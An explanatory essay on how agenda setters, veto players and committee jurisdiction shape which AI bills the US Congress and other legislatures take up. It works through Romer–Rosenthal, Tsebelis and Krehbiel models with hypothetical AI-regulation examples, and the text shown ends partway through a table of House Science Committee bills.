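# How agenda control and veto points decide which AI risks legislatures address

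## How a legislature decides what to vote on

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals a legislature votes on, in what form and in what order. Someone has to hold this power because legislators introduce far more bills than they can debate. In the US Congress of 2023–24, members introduced more than 15,000 bills, and fewer than 300 became law. Some kinds of AI bill have advanced much further than others. In the spring of 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. The House vote was 409 to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Bills on catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from the most capable AI models, have made much less progress. In September 2026 senators were promoting three measures, for a compulsory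 shutdown mechanism, a ban on superintelligence and broader safety rules, but none had a date for a vote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Bills against algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of protected groups by automated decisions, have waited longer. Sponsors introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess such systems for bias, in four successive Congresses from 2019 on, and by the end of 2025 neither chamber had voted on it. Popularity alone doesn't determine which bills get a vote, since most US voters also want new AI regulation, according to a Reuters poll cited in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

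### From proposal to signature

Most legislatures take a bill through roughly the same steps, and at each step somebody can stop it. The example here is a bill that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, plans for 2027. Her deputy chief of staff told Reuters that it would require independent experts to evaluate leading AI models against safety standards. Her party won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and takes over in January.

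Any member of Congress can introduce a bill without anyone's permission, so an introduction is weak evidence of a bill's prospects. By mid-September 2026, members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Outsiders, including the president, need a member to introduce a bill for them. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework of ideas on child safety, AI replicas of real people and preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Republicans as looking to the White House for direction, but members still had to turn the ideas into bills.

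The proposer also chooses which measures to combine in a bill. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a wider one, the Great American AI Act. A member who likes the audits but dislikes the rest of the wider bill would face a different choice on each bill, so the definition of agenda control should include "in what form".

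The next step is referral, which sends a bill to one or more committees. In the House, the Speaker refers bills according to committee jurisdiction, meaning the subjects on which a committee has the right to receive and amend bills. Trahan's bill would probably go to Energy and Commerce. Axios reported that this committee and the Senate Commerce Committee would have primary jurisdiction over any AI proposal.

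The committee chair then decides whether to hold hearings and whether to call a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it onward. Most bills go no further than this stage, and a chair who dislikes a bill can stop it without a vote by leaving it off the schedule. In January the chairs pass from Republicans to Democrats. Democratic lawmakers and their allies told Reuters that they want the committees partly to hold hearings, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas has said that AI executives should testify under oath. Hearings can make a subject harder for leaders to ignore, even though they don't change the law.

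If the committee approves the bill, the chamber's leaders decide when, or whether, the whole membership takes it up. In mid-September 2026, a group of House Democrats wanted lawmakers to pass AI safeguards before a recess due to last into early November. They could not call a vote themselves, so they asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Although the House was not taking up safety rules, it was preparing to vote on another AI-related measure, a bill to shield residents from data-centre costs, as St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*.

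Senators gave their own reasons for the stall that week. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed to unfinished work on the budget and election security and doubted that Congress would get to AI. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress acts only after a shock: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Industry resistance looks like a weaker explanation than usual. Stanciuc reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just said that AI companies must slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him. Still, calling for a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to a particular bill, and companies can praise regulation in general while opposing each draft.

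If the House passes Trahan's bill, the Senate must then pass the same text, and agreement on the general aim may not be enough. Children's online safety has support in both parties and both chambers, but Axios reported that in March 2026 the House committee advanced a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that the Senate would not accept.

In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule. In a letter of 19 November 2026 to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI. He wanted the next leader to have a plan for regulation from the first day, covering outside evaluation of AI systems and the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he proposed a select committee on AI. Schumer, whom colleagues expected to win the post, had already named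 protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres as one of his priorities for the year. Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, by Hickenlooper's count, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so a testing bill would need some Republican support.

Finally, the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, but Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He thought a crisis might overcome the president's opposition. He also mentioned another route, the must-pass bill, which leaders feel bound to enact, such as the yearly defence authorisation. Lawmakers can attach a provision on a different subject, called a rider,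 to such a bill, and the rider passes or fails with it.

### Agenda control, veto players and veto points

Agenda control comes in two forms. Positive agenda power is the power to put a proposal to a vote. Gatekeeping, or negative agenda power, is the power to prevent that vote. The Speaker largely holds both. Committee chairs have much more of the negative kind. A chair can hold Trahan's bill in committee for two years but cannot make the House vote on it.

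Gatekeeping is attractive because, unlike an open vote, it requires hardly anyone to take a position. Members who would find it awkward to vote against protecting teenagers, or against testing dangerous systems, never have to. House leaders used this power even on the deepfake ban, which they declined to bring to the floor in 2024 (Deseret News, 2025).

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the term in a 1995 article and developed it in his book *Veto Players* (2002). He distinguished institutional veto players, which a constitution creates, such as the U.S. House, Senate and president, from partisan ones, which are parties whose votes a government needs, such as those in a German or Dutch coalition. If any veto player refuses, the status quo (the law that applies when nothing passes) remains. The win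 set is Tsebelis's term for the proposals that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the win set but never enlarge it. A related term, the pivot, refers to the member whose vote decides whether a required majority exists, such as the sixtieth senator.

A veto point is a stage of lawmaking at which somebody can stop a proposal. The political scientist Ellen Immergut used the idea in her 1990 comparison of health policy in Switzerland, France and Sweden. Doctors' associations in all three countries resisted national health insurance, but the resulting laws differed greatly. Immergut attributed the difference to the stages at which opponents could influence a law. In Switzerland they could threaten a referendum, and legislators trimmed their plans to avoid one. In Sweden the cabinet negotiated a deal and a reliable parliamentary majority approved it, so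 doctors could not use parliament to block the law, even though it had the legal power to refuse.

Her cases show why it helps to distinguish the two terms. A veto player is a person or group that can block a bill, and a veto point is a stage at which a bill can be blocked. A veto point matters only when whoever controls it wants to block the bill. Elections change who controls each point but not the points themselves. After January, committees may no longer block bills on AI testing, but the president may well veto them, even though the rules at both stages haven't changed.

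"Gatekeeper" is a more accurate term for a committee chair than Tsebelis's "veto player", because the House can act without the chair's agreement if 218 members sign a discharge petition to pull a bill out of committee. Few petitions reach that number, partly because signing one means defying colleagues whose help a member will need later. For most AI bills, the practical effect is the same as if the chair had a veto.

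### Power over what never comes up

Decades before political scientists had a formal vocabulary for agenda control, E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that every political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, so that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He thought the outcome of a fight depends on how many people join it, so the side winning a private dispute wants to keep it private and the losing side wants an audience. Casar's wish for sworn testimony from AI executives is a clear example of seeking an audience.

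In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized the method Robert Dahl had just used to study New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl picked out important public decisions and checked who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this misses people who use their power to limit public debate to subjects harmless to them. They gave the example of a professor who resolves to attack a settled policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent. He may fear looking disloyal or expect to be alone. Or he may have concluded that the college would shelve his proposal for good, in which case its procedures kept him from raising it.

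Critics replied that nobody can count events that did not happen, and that silence often means people don't care. Matthew Crenson tried to answer them in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which US Steel dominated, waited until 1962, and the company had barely needed to lobby. The comparison is suggestive, but the towns may have differed in ways other than their employers.

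The objection applies fully to AI harms on which nobody drafted a bill, but it is weaker for bills that were introduced, because their text, sponsors and referral dates are on record, as is the lack of a vote. The lack of a vote could still have several causes. Leaders may have blocked a bill that would have passed, avoided a vote on one that would have lost, or (Scott's explanation) run out of time.

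### The harms in question

Six kinds of AI harm come up again and again in legislatures.

- Algorithmic discrimination: unfair treatment of protected groups by automated decisions, for example in hiring or lending.
- Intimate-image deepfakes and child abuse material: AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent, and any such images of children.
- Chatbots and minors: harm to children who talk with AI companions or assistants, including sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.
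- Military use and chip exports: AI in weapons and targeting, and the sale of advanced AI chips to rival states.
- Energy costs of data centres: higher electricity bills for households as utilities build capacity for AI companies.
- Catastrophic risk: mass harm from frontier models, through misuse or through loss of human control.

Politicians often group different AI risks together. Hickenlooper's letter covers energy bills, farmers' water and a catastrophic incident in one paragraph, and the bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2026 covers national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Bundling can win a bill more supporters, but it can also give more committees jurisdiction over it.

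### Who holds these powers in four systems

Trahan's idea would be handled very differently in other legislatures. A member of the European Parliament could not introduce it and would have to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose it. A British backbencher could introduce it but would then compete for time on the thirteen Fridays a session that the House of Commons sets aside for such bills. State rules vary, but a California legislator, for example, could get it through the committee on its subject and still see it fail in the committee that reviews its cost.

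| System | Who may propose | Who schedules | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Any member, in his or her own chamber | The Speaker and majority leaders in the House; the majority leader in the Senate | Committee chairs; House leaders; 41 senators who refuse to end debate; either chamber; the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override |
| US state (California) | Any member of either house; voters, by ballot initiative | Committee chairs and the leaders of each house | Subject committees; the appropriations committees; either house; the governor, unless two-thirds of both houses override |
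| European Union | The Commission; Parliament, the Council (the member governments) and citizens can only request a proposal | Parliament's committees and political group leaders; in the Council, the government holding the rotating presidency | A majority in Parliament; in the Council, at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population; the Commission, by withdrawing its proposal |
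| United Kingdom | Any MP or peer, though ministers bring most bills that pass | The government, on most Commons sitting days | The Commons majority; for backbenchers' bills, a few MPs who use up the time; the Lords can delay most bills by about a year |

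## The model: how proposers and vetoers limit what can pass

The standard model of agenda control began with school budgets. In many American school districts, a board proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, the district falls back on an amount that the law sets in advance. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, asked how much spending a board that wants the largest possible budget can get residents to approve when they want less. Residents can choose only between the board's offer and the fallback, so if the fallback is bad enough they will accept far more spending than they would have chosen. Economists usually assumed that the voter in the middle gets the budget he or she prefers because candidates competing for office have to promise it, but a school board has no competitor.

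The same reasoning applies when a legislature votes on an AI law. The person who decides what members vote on is the setter.

### One proposer and one majority

Laws on one AI harm can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban on the systems that cause it). Each legislator has an ideal point on the scale and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it. In this example, the status quo is a few light rules, at 10. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on the stricter side as on the looser side, is at 50. The agenda setter makes one proposal, and the law stays at 10 if a majority rejects it.

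The median member's ideal of 50 is 40 points from the status quo, so that member accepts anything within 40 points of 50, from 10 to 90. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so 90 itself passes.) Members with stricter ideals accept those proposals too, and together with the median member they form a majority. In general, a member with ideal m who faces a status quo of q accepts anything between q and 2m − q.

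A setter at 20 proposes 20 and gets it. A setter at 100 would like 100, but the median legislator would vote that down, so the setter proposes 90. A setter at 5 wants looser rules than the present ones, which no majority would accept, so it proposes nothing.

None of these setters proposes 50, the median member's ideal. A law at 90 is exactly as far from that ideal as the old law was, so the median gains nothing and the setter at 100 gets the whole benefit of the change. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a paper on bargaining with private information, has the same result. With the status quo at 0 and the vetoer's ideal at θ, the proposer gets a policy of 2θ. The setter at 5 is a gatekeeper who keeps the bill from a vote, so no recorded vote shows that more than half the chamber wants stricter rules.

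The setter needs protection from colleagues to get these results. Shepsle and Weingast point out in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that other members can get round a committee with a discharge petition or by amending its bill. The right to amend can also keep bills from reaching a vote. If members can rewrite any bill that reaches them, they will move it to 50. A setter at 100 would accept that, but a setter at 20 would not, because 50 is 30 points away and the present law is only 10 points away. A chair at 20 who would have offered a mild bill for a yes-or-no vote therefore keeps it in committee.

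The status quo matters as much as the setter's wishes. If the law stood at 40, the setter at 100 could get only 60, and if it stood at 50 or above, no majority would make it stricter. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where each school district's fallback budget was its 1916 tax base, raised by 6% a year. Many districts had such a low base that a "no" vote left them with nothing. The model predicts that those districts will spend more than similar ones with a generous base. If spending simply matched what the median voter wanted, the 1916 base would make no difference.

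Romer and Rosenthal thought that a sunset bill then before Congress, which its supporters hoped would cut waste, might raise spending. The bill would have required Congress to reapprove federal programmes at least every five years, so an agency could confront Congress with the loss of a programme that most members wanted to keep. An AI law with an expiry date would give similar leverage to whoever wrote the renewal, provided that members strongly wanted to avoid having no law.

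### Adding the Senate and the president

A majority in one chamber is rarely enough in the United States. If the Senate pivot, the sixtieth senator, is at 30, that senator accepts anything from 10 to 50. A president at 15 accepts only 10 to 20, so the win set shrinks to that range. The setter at 100, who could get 90 from the median member alone, now gets 20, the same as the setter at 20. The setter at 5 still offers nothing, because that setter prefers the status quo of 10 to anything higher.

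Vetoers take away most of the setter's influence over the content of a law, but the setter keeps full power to block it. An advocate who puts an ally in charge of a committee may therefore find that the ally can do little to shape laws, even though an opponent in the same post could have done a lot of damage by blocking them.

The president's limit of 20 assumes an absolute veto, but Congress can override the president. *Veto Games*, a formal treatment of the subject, shows that a veto is weaker than an absolute one even if overturning it takes a unanimous legislature. Suppose the member who would complete the two-thirds majority is at 25. That member and everyone stricter accept anything up to 40, so the setter at 100 can pass 40 over the president's objection. How much a hostile president matters therefore depends on how far the members closest to him are from his position.

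Now consider a harm that everyone agrees on. The status quo is 0, and the median member, the Senate pivot and the president all have ideals between 60 and 80. The least strict of them, at 60, would accept anything up to 120 if the scale went that far, so a setter at 80 can propose 80 and pass it. The resulting law is stronger than the one in the previous example, even though the sixty-vote threshold and the veto are the same.

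The House's near-unanimous vote for the deepfake ban looks like this second case. A margin that wide doesn't mean members agreed on the details. If every member's preferred law was between 60 and 80, a setter at 60 could have passed 60 and a setter at 100 could have passed 100, and members who preferred something narrower would still have voted yes. Agreement that something must be done leaves whoever writes the bill more room than in the contested case, where the choice of setter moves the law by at most 10 points.

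Strictly, the model predicts a weak law on the contested harm, not a stall. A complete stall happens if the setter is like the one at 5, or if the president is at 10 or below and would veto any tightening. It can also happen because legislating takes effort. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, notes that players then leave the law alone if they could improve it only slightly, so legislators may decide that a move from 10 to 20 isn't worth a year of hearings.

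The consensus example has a weakness too, because the model doesn't explain the delay. It assumes that proposing has no downside and that the chamber has unlimited time, so a setter who wants a law that everyone will accept proposes it at once. But House leaders declined to bring the deepfake ban to the floor in 2024, although support for it can hardly have been much lower than a few months later. The positions in both examples are also invented. Because anyone can choose ideal points after a bill has died to make the model "predict" its death, the model explains an outcome only where there is separate evidence of what the president and the pivotal members wanted.

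### Which vetoes matter, and when nothing can move

Tsebelis's rule is that adding a veto player never enlarges the win set, because the new player can block proposals the others accept but can't revive ones they reject. Moving a veto player further from the others along the same line never enlarges it either. If the president moved from 15 to 12, the ceiling would drop from 20 to 14.

Removing vetoes can also let more proposals pass. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the example of the European Community, where any member government could once block a proposal. The Single European Act, signed in 1987 by his account, let a large majority of governments decide instead, and within five years they had adopted hundreds of measures to complete the single market.

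He also showed that a veto player whose ideal lies between those of two other veto players doesn't change what can pass, and he calls such a player absorbed. When there is only one issue, positions fall on a line, and everyone on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the proposal and the status quo prefers the proposal. If the president at 15 and the median member at 50 are both on that side, so is the senator at 30. With more than one issue, a dividing line or plane replaces the midpoint, and the argument is the same.

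In the contested example, abolishing the filibuster would still leave the setter at 100 with a result of 20, because the president is at 15. If the president were at 70, however, the Senate pivot would be the tightest constraint, and abolition would raise the setter's result from 50 to 90. France offers a real example of a blocking power whose effect depends on who holds office. When the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, his signature on a government decree is a formality. In 1986 the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign its decrees. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

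Veto players are harder to count in the United States because its parties are less disciplined. Majorities in each chamber shift from bill to bill, and Tsebelis argues that this leaves room for small changes even where three unified players would be deadlocked. He uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's health plan failed as a whole in the 1990s while modest reforms later passed.

In *Pivotal Politics*, Keith Krehbiel focuses on the pivots. He argues that deadlock is normal even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and that successful bills usually have large bipartisan majorities. Magazinnik explains in the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process* that in Krehbiel's model the median legislator makes the proposal, which can then be filibustered or vetoed.

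Krehbiel's gridlock interval is the set of status quos that nobody can shift under these rules. Its ends on the strictness scale depend on the senators who could block a loosening of the law as well as those who could block a tightening. If the pivot for loosening is at 70, and the president is at 15 and the override pivot at 25 as before, any law between 25 and 70 is stuck. At 35, for instance, the median member and everyone stricter want a tougher law, but the Senate pivot at 30 won't end debate on one. A looser law fails because the senator at 70 would block it.

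Suppose next that an election replaces the president at 15 with one at 70. The interval becomes 30 to 70, only five points narrower, because a bill still needs sixty votes to move policy in either direction. Even a widely covered election may therefore do little for a stalled AI bill. Sometimes, though, a five-point change is enough to let a bill pass. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills, and Clinton signed one in 1993, within weeks of taking office.

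The filibuster pivot explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s, when senators used the filibuster sparingly, and the veto pivot explains more when the president has enough public support to make a veto threat credible. Magazinnik also lists assumptions that might break the model if they are false: policies lie on a single scale, members can amend bills freely, and there are no parties, interest groups, or local spending to trade. Party leaders' control of the House floor is the most obvious omission. The single-scale assumption also matters because, under it, the order in which members vote on rival versions of a bill makes little difference.

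### Why the order of votes can decide the winner

AI bills often combine two questions, how strict the rules should be and whether federal rules should displace state ones. Suppose a legislature is choosing among no bill (N), a set of federal safety rules (S), and the same rules plus preemption (P), and that its three equal-sized blocs rank these options differently.

- Safety advocates want the rules and would rather keep state laws too, but they would accept preemption as the price: S, then P, then N.
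- Members close to industry want one national standard and would rather have no bill than another layer of rules: P, then N, then S.
- Defenders of the states distrust federal rules and dislike preemption even more: N, then S, then P.

Each ranking makes sense by itself, but the majority's choices form a cycle. S beats P with the votes of the advocates and the defenders of the states, P beats N with the votes of the advocates and the industry bloc, and N beats S with the votes of the industry bloc and the defenders of the states. No option beats both of the others, so the result depends on which two come up first. The table shows the final result for each order, both when members vote for the option they prefer each time and when they look ahead to the second vote.

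| First vote | The winner then faces | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| S against P | N | N | P |
| P against N | S | S | N |
| N against S | P | P | S |

Whoever chooses the order of votes can get any of the three results in either column. When voters are sincere, the person choosing the order does this by putting their own preferred option last.

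Legislatures usually settle amendments first and vote last on the bill against no bill, as in the first row. Members who vote sincerely choose S over P and then reject S, so nothing passes, although a majority prefers P to nothing. The safety advocates could prevent this by voting to add preemption to a bill they would rather keep clean. That may be sensible, but it is hard to explain to voters who see only that their representative supported cancelling state AI laws. Real fights over preemption bills are much more complicated, but a cycle like this can make a bill fail even when a majority supports some version of it.

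McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when policies differ on several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can in general lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Voting cycles are therefore not limited to examples with three options, and someone who controls the sequence of votes could in principle lead a legislature to almost any result.

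Later work disagrees about how far this conclusion holds. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that it is much easier to lead votes towards the middle of the members' positions than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* finds that the agendas Congress uses give the setter more influence than earlier theory suggested. Theorists had found that members who look ahead greatly reduce the setter's power, but they had studied only the simplest kind of agenda.

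In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model voters who look ahead and a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. McKelvey's result relied on short-sighted voters, and earlier work on voters who look ahead generally assumed that the setter fixes the whole sequence of proposals in advance. In the 2023 model, the setter gets her favourite policy if there are enough rounds and if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that she and some majority both prefer.

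Suppose the setter in the three-bloc example ranks the options S, P, N, and there are two rounds of voting, starting from no bill. She proposes P first. If P fails, she will propose it again in the last round, and it will pass because P beats N. If P passes, she will propose S in the last round, and it will pass because S beats P. Members who look ahead therefore know that the first vote is a choice between S and P. The defenders of the states like P least, but they vote for it because it leads to S, and the setter gets her favourite.

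The setter needs a deadline for this, because the chance to reopen every decision severely limits her when talks can go on forever. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter gains by inventing an excuse to stop. Congress has such a deadline every two years, when all unfinished bills die.

Majorities can cycle easily, yet most laws stay unchanged for years. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that this is because legislative rules prevent most of the comparisons that would keep a cycle going. Committees have separate jurisdictions, amendments have to be relevant, and members consider one part of a subject at a time. In the example, two different rules could each end the cycle, but with different winners. A rule that keeps preemption out of a safety bill leaves only S against N, and N wins. A rule that lets a committee send its bill to the floor without amendments could leave only P against N, and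 P wins.

William Riker objected in 1980 that members who understand how a rule affects their favourite policy will fight over the rule, and that majorities over rules can cycle just as majorities over policies can. He was right that rules are political, but they change more slowly than majorities on a single bill, partly because nobody knows which side a rule will help in ten years. Convincing examples of cycles in real legislatures are also scarce. Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) disputes nearly all of Riker's historical cases. But a leader who keeps an option off the floor also prevents the vote that would have revealed a cycle, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence that cycles are rare than it seems.

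### Where the models strain

The setter model leaves out the trades legislators make across issues. If Congress passed 40 instead of 20 in the contested-harm example with the president at 15, the president would end up 20 points worse off, while the setter at 100 and the median member would each gain 20. If all three care about the issue equally, the two winners could compensate the president with something else he wants and still come out ahead. A bill that could not pass on its own may therefore pass as part of a bargain.

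Trades also strengthen the setter within a chamber. Ali and colleagues show that a setter who can add local spending or other transfers to any decision can obtain her favourite policy under every voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. She doesn't have to make the transfers, because being able to offer them to someone else is enough. This guarantee doesn't hold when someone has a veto, which is a reason to expect leaders to have more control over what the House passes than over what becomes law.

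The models so far also assume that the setter knows exactly what everyone will accept. No president would then need to veto a bill, since nobody would send one that was bound to fail. Suppose instead that the setter at 100 thinks there is a 60% chance that the president is at 15 and a 40% chance that he is at 25. An offer of 20 is certain to pass and gains 10 points. An offer of 40 passes only if the president is at 25, but it then gains 30 points, for an average of 12. A setter who wants the highest average gain will offer 40, even though the president will veto it 60% of the time, so a veto here results from a reasonable gamble rather than a mistake.

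The setter can do better by offering a choice. A bill that lets the president choose either 20 or 30 gains 10 points from the reluctant president and 20 from the willing one, who is equally far from both levels. The average gain is 14, and neither president vetoes the bill. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) study such menus in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*. When the risk of a veto is serious, the proposer often does best by letting the vetoer pick any level between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, which removes most of the advantage of proposing. Real statutes do something like this when they authorise spending up to a ceiling. A safety law that lets an agency choose the thresholds may exist for the same reason, although legislators also delegate because they lack the expertise to choose.

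Because Congress can send a second bill after a veto, a president who expects a milder version next year has a reason to refuse this one. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, find that when both sides are patient, the president's private knowledge of his own preferences can take away most of the proposer's bargaining power. Under some conditions the model also allows an outcome in which the proposer keeps nearly all of it, so the theory doesn't give a firm prediction about repeated vetoes.

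Of the model's assumptions, a fixed status quo fits AI least well. A school district's fallback budget is a set number, but the fallback on AI is whatever happens if legislators do nothing, and that changes as the systems change. Tsebelis remarked that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". An unamended law written for one year's chatbots may give much less protection against the next year's autonomous agents. New state laws have the opposite effect, making the default stricter for companies while Congress does nothing.

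If the default on the contested harm slides from 10 to 0, the president at 15 will accept anything up to 30, so the setter at 100 can get 30 instead of 20. Each point the default falls raises the president's limit by one point. If the law starts inside the gridlock interval, a sudden fall allows a stricter new law than a slow one. With the override pivot at 25, a gradual slide from 30 to 24 allows a law no stricter than 26, while an accident that showed the real level of protection to be 10 would allow a law at 40. Senator Warner's remark that Congress acts only after a shock fits this pattern, although an accident would probably change members' ideals as well as their view of the existing law.

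The chair at 5 had nothing to propose when the law stood at 10, but now that the law has slid to 0, the chair wants a slightly stricter one, and every vetoer will accept a bill at 5. Once that bill passes, the president will accept at most 25, down from 30. A weak law can therefore reduce how strict a bill the next proposer can pass, so a chair who wants light rules has good reason to move early.

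## Committee jurisdiction in the US Congress

A committee chair can hold back a bill, or push through a milder one first, only if the bill goes to that chair's committee. Which committee should receive an AI bill is often debatable. No full committee of Congress has AI in its name, and most can claim some part of it through subjects they already cover, such as banking or defence.

### How a bill reaches a committee

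The Speaker formally refers bills in the House, but the Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on procedure, makes the day-to-day decisions. The Parliamentarian starts from Rule X, which lists each committee's subjects. Most entries are broad, so more than one committee can often claim a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (2020). The Energy and Commerce Committee's entry, for example, includes "interstate and foreign commerce generally", which could cover almost any rule for companies. The Science Committee's narrower entry covers scientific research and names agencies including the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but doesn't regulate companies.

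In 1974 the House let the Speaker send one bill to several committees. Speakers did this often over the next twenty years, partly to avoid choosing between rival claims (Congressional Research Service 2008). Since 1995 the Speaker has had to name one primary committee, the one with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject. Other committees can receive an additional referral at the same time, or a sequential referral after the primary committee has reported the bill (approved it and sent it on to the House). The primary committee's chair has the most power to delay the bill. The Speaker can set a deadline for any committee and always does so for a sequential referral, so a committee with a secondary claim will find it hard to delay a bill that the Speaker wants.

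Referrals also change jurisdiction over time. David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) distinguishes the jurisdiction written in the rules from what he calls common-law jurisdiction, which committees build up by receiving bills on subjects the rules don't clearly assign. He argues that committees gain most of their new jurisdiction this way, and that formal rewrites of the rules have largely confirmed changes that had already happened. The first referral on a new subject can matter more than the bill itself, because the House treats it as a precedent. According to the introduction to a House Rules Committee packet of papers by Oleszek and Beth, similar bills go to the same committee, as do later amendments to any that become law. Committees can also claim jurisdiction through oversight, where they overlap more than they do over bills.

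Sponsors can write a bill so that it is referred to a committee likely to support it. A well-known case is the civil rights legislation of 1963. James Eastland, a Mississippi segregationist, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, so supporters introduced the ban on discrimination in hotels and restaurants as a separate Senate bill. They based it on Congress's power over interstate commerce, and it went to the Commerce Committee. In the House, where the Judiciary chair supported civil rights, they sent the whole package to Judiciary.

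The TAKE IT DOWN Act may be a recent example of a bill worded to reach a particular committee. Federal crimes normally belong to the Judiciary committees, but this act puts its criminal ban on publishing nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, into the Communications Act and has the Federal Trade Commission enforce its rules on removing them. Both fall under the Commerce committees, and Ted Cruz, the lead sponsor, chaired Senate Commerce when the act passed. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such deepfakes sue, went to Judiciary. Sponsors seldom admit to choosing a committee, and the wording may have sound legal reasons.

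When referring a House bill, the Speaker and Parliamentarian may also consider the sponsor's committee assignments and known expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). A bill's wording probably matters more in the Senate, because a bill there normally goes only to the committee with jurisdiction over its predominant subject.

### How an amendment can bring in a second committee

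Amendments can undo a sponsor's careful drafting, but the House requires them to be germane, meaning on the same subject as the bill. One test is whether the amendment falls within the jurisdiction of the committee handling the bill. The House enforces the germaneness rule only if a member objects.

Suppose the Science Committee is considering a bill requiring NIST to write voluntary guidance on chatbots for children, and a member proposes fines for companies that ignore the guidance. Consumer protection belongs to Energy and Commerce, so an opponent can object and the chair will probably rule the amendment out. If nobody objects and the committee adopts it, the Speaker can send the reported bill to Energy and Commerce for a sequential referral. The bill would then have to get past a second chair, so a sponsor who likes the fines may still oppose the amendment.

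Committees often avoid delays over jurisdiction by exchanging letters in which one lets a bill go ahead without giving up its claim to the subject. They also settle disputes while members are drafting bills. Oleszek (2007) warned in *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* that such disputes can sometimes stop a bill. A committee can't avoid them by writing its own bill on another committee's subject, because House precedents generally bar it from reporting on matters that the House has not referred to it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*).

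### Ten bills from the Science Committee

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, each with at most one vote against. Each bill assigns work to NIST or the NSF or sets up research resources. According to the committee's summaries, none would impose a safety duty on an AI company. The table draws on the committee Republicans' vote list and the committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, which includes two withdrawn amendments that the Republican list omits. The table leaves out eight adopted substitute texts that made technical changes.

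| Bill | Vote | Amendments adopted | Amendments withdrawn or defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act: voluntary guidance on preparing federal data for AI training | 29–0 | Align the guidance with privacy law | None |
| AI Security and Innovation Act: puts the federal AI testing centre into law | 29–0 | Standards for AI agents; research on explaining how models work; study of automated AI research | Withdrawn: child-safety assessments; $100 million a year for the centre; more technical experts; funding and loan reimbursement |
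| CREATE AI Act: shared computing power and data for researchers | 29–0 | Make the resources interoperable | None |
| NSF AI Education Act: scholarships and training | 33–0 | Workshops on how classroom AI affects children | Defeated: writing the NSF's EXPANDAI programme into law; up to eight AI centres at community and technical colleges |
| LIFT AI Act: AI literacy in schools | 34–1 | None | Withdrawn: one by Luz Rivas |
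| READ AI Models Act: voluntary templates for documenting models | 35–0 | Keep foreign countries of concern out of the pilot | None |
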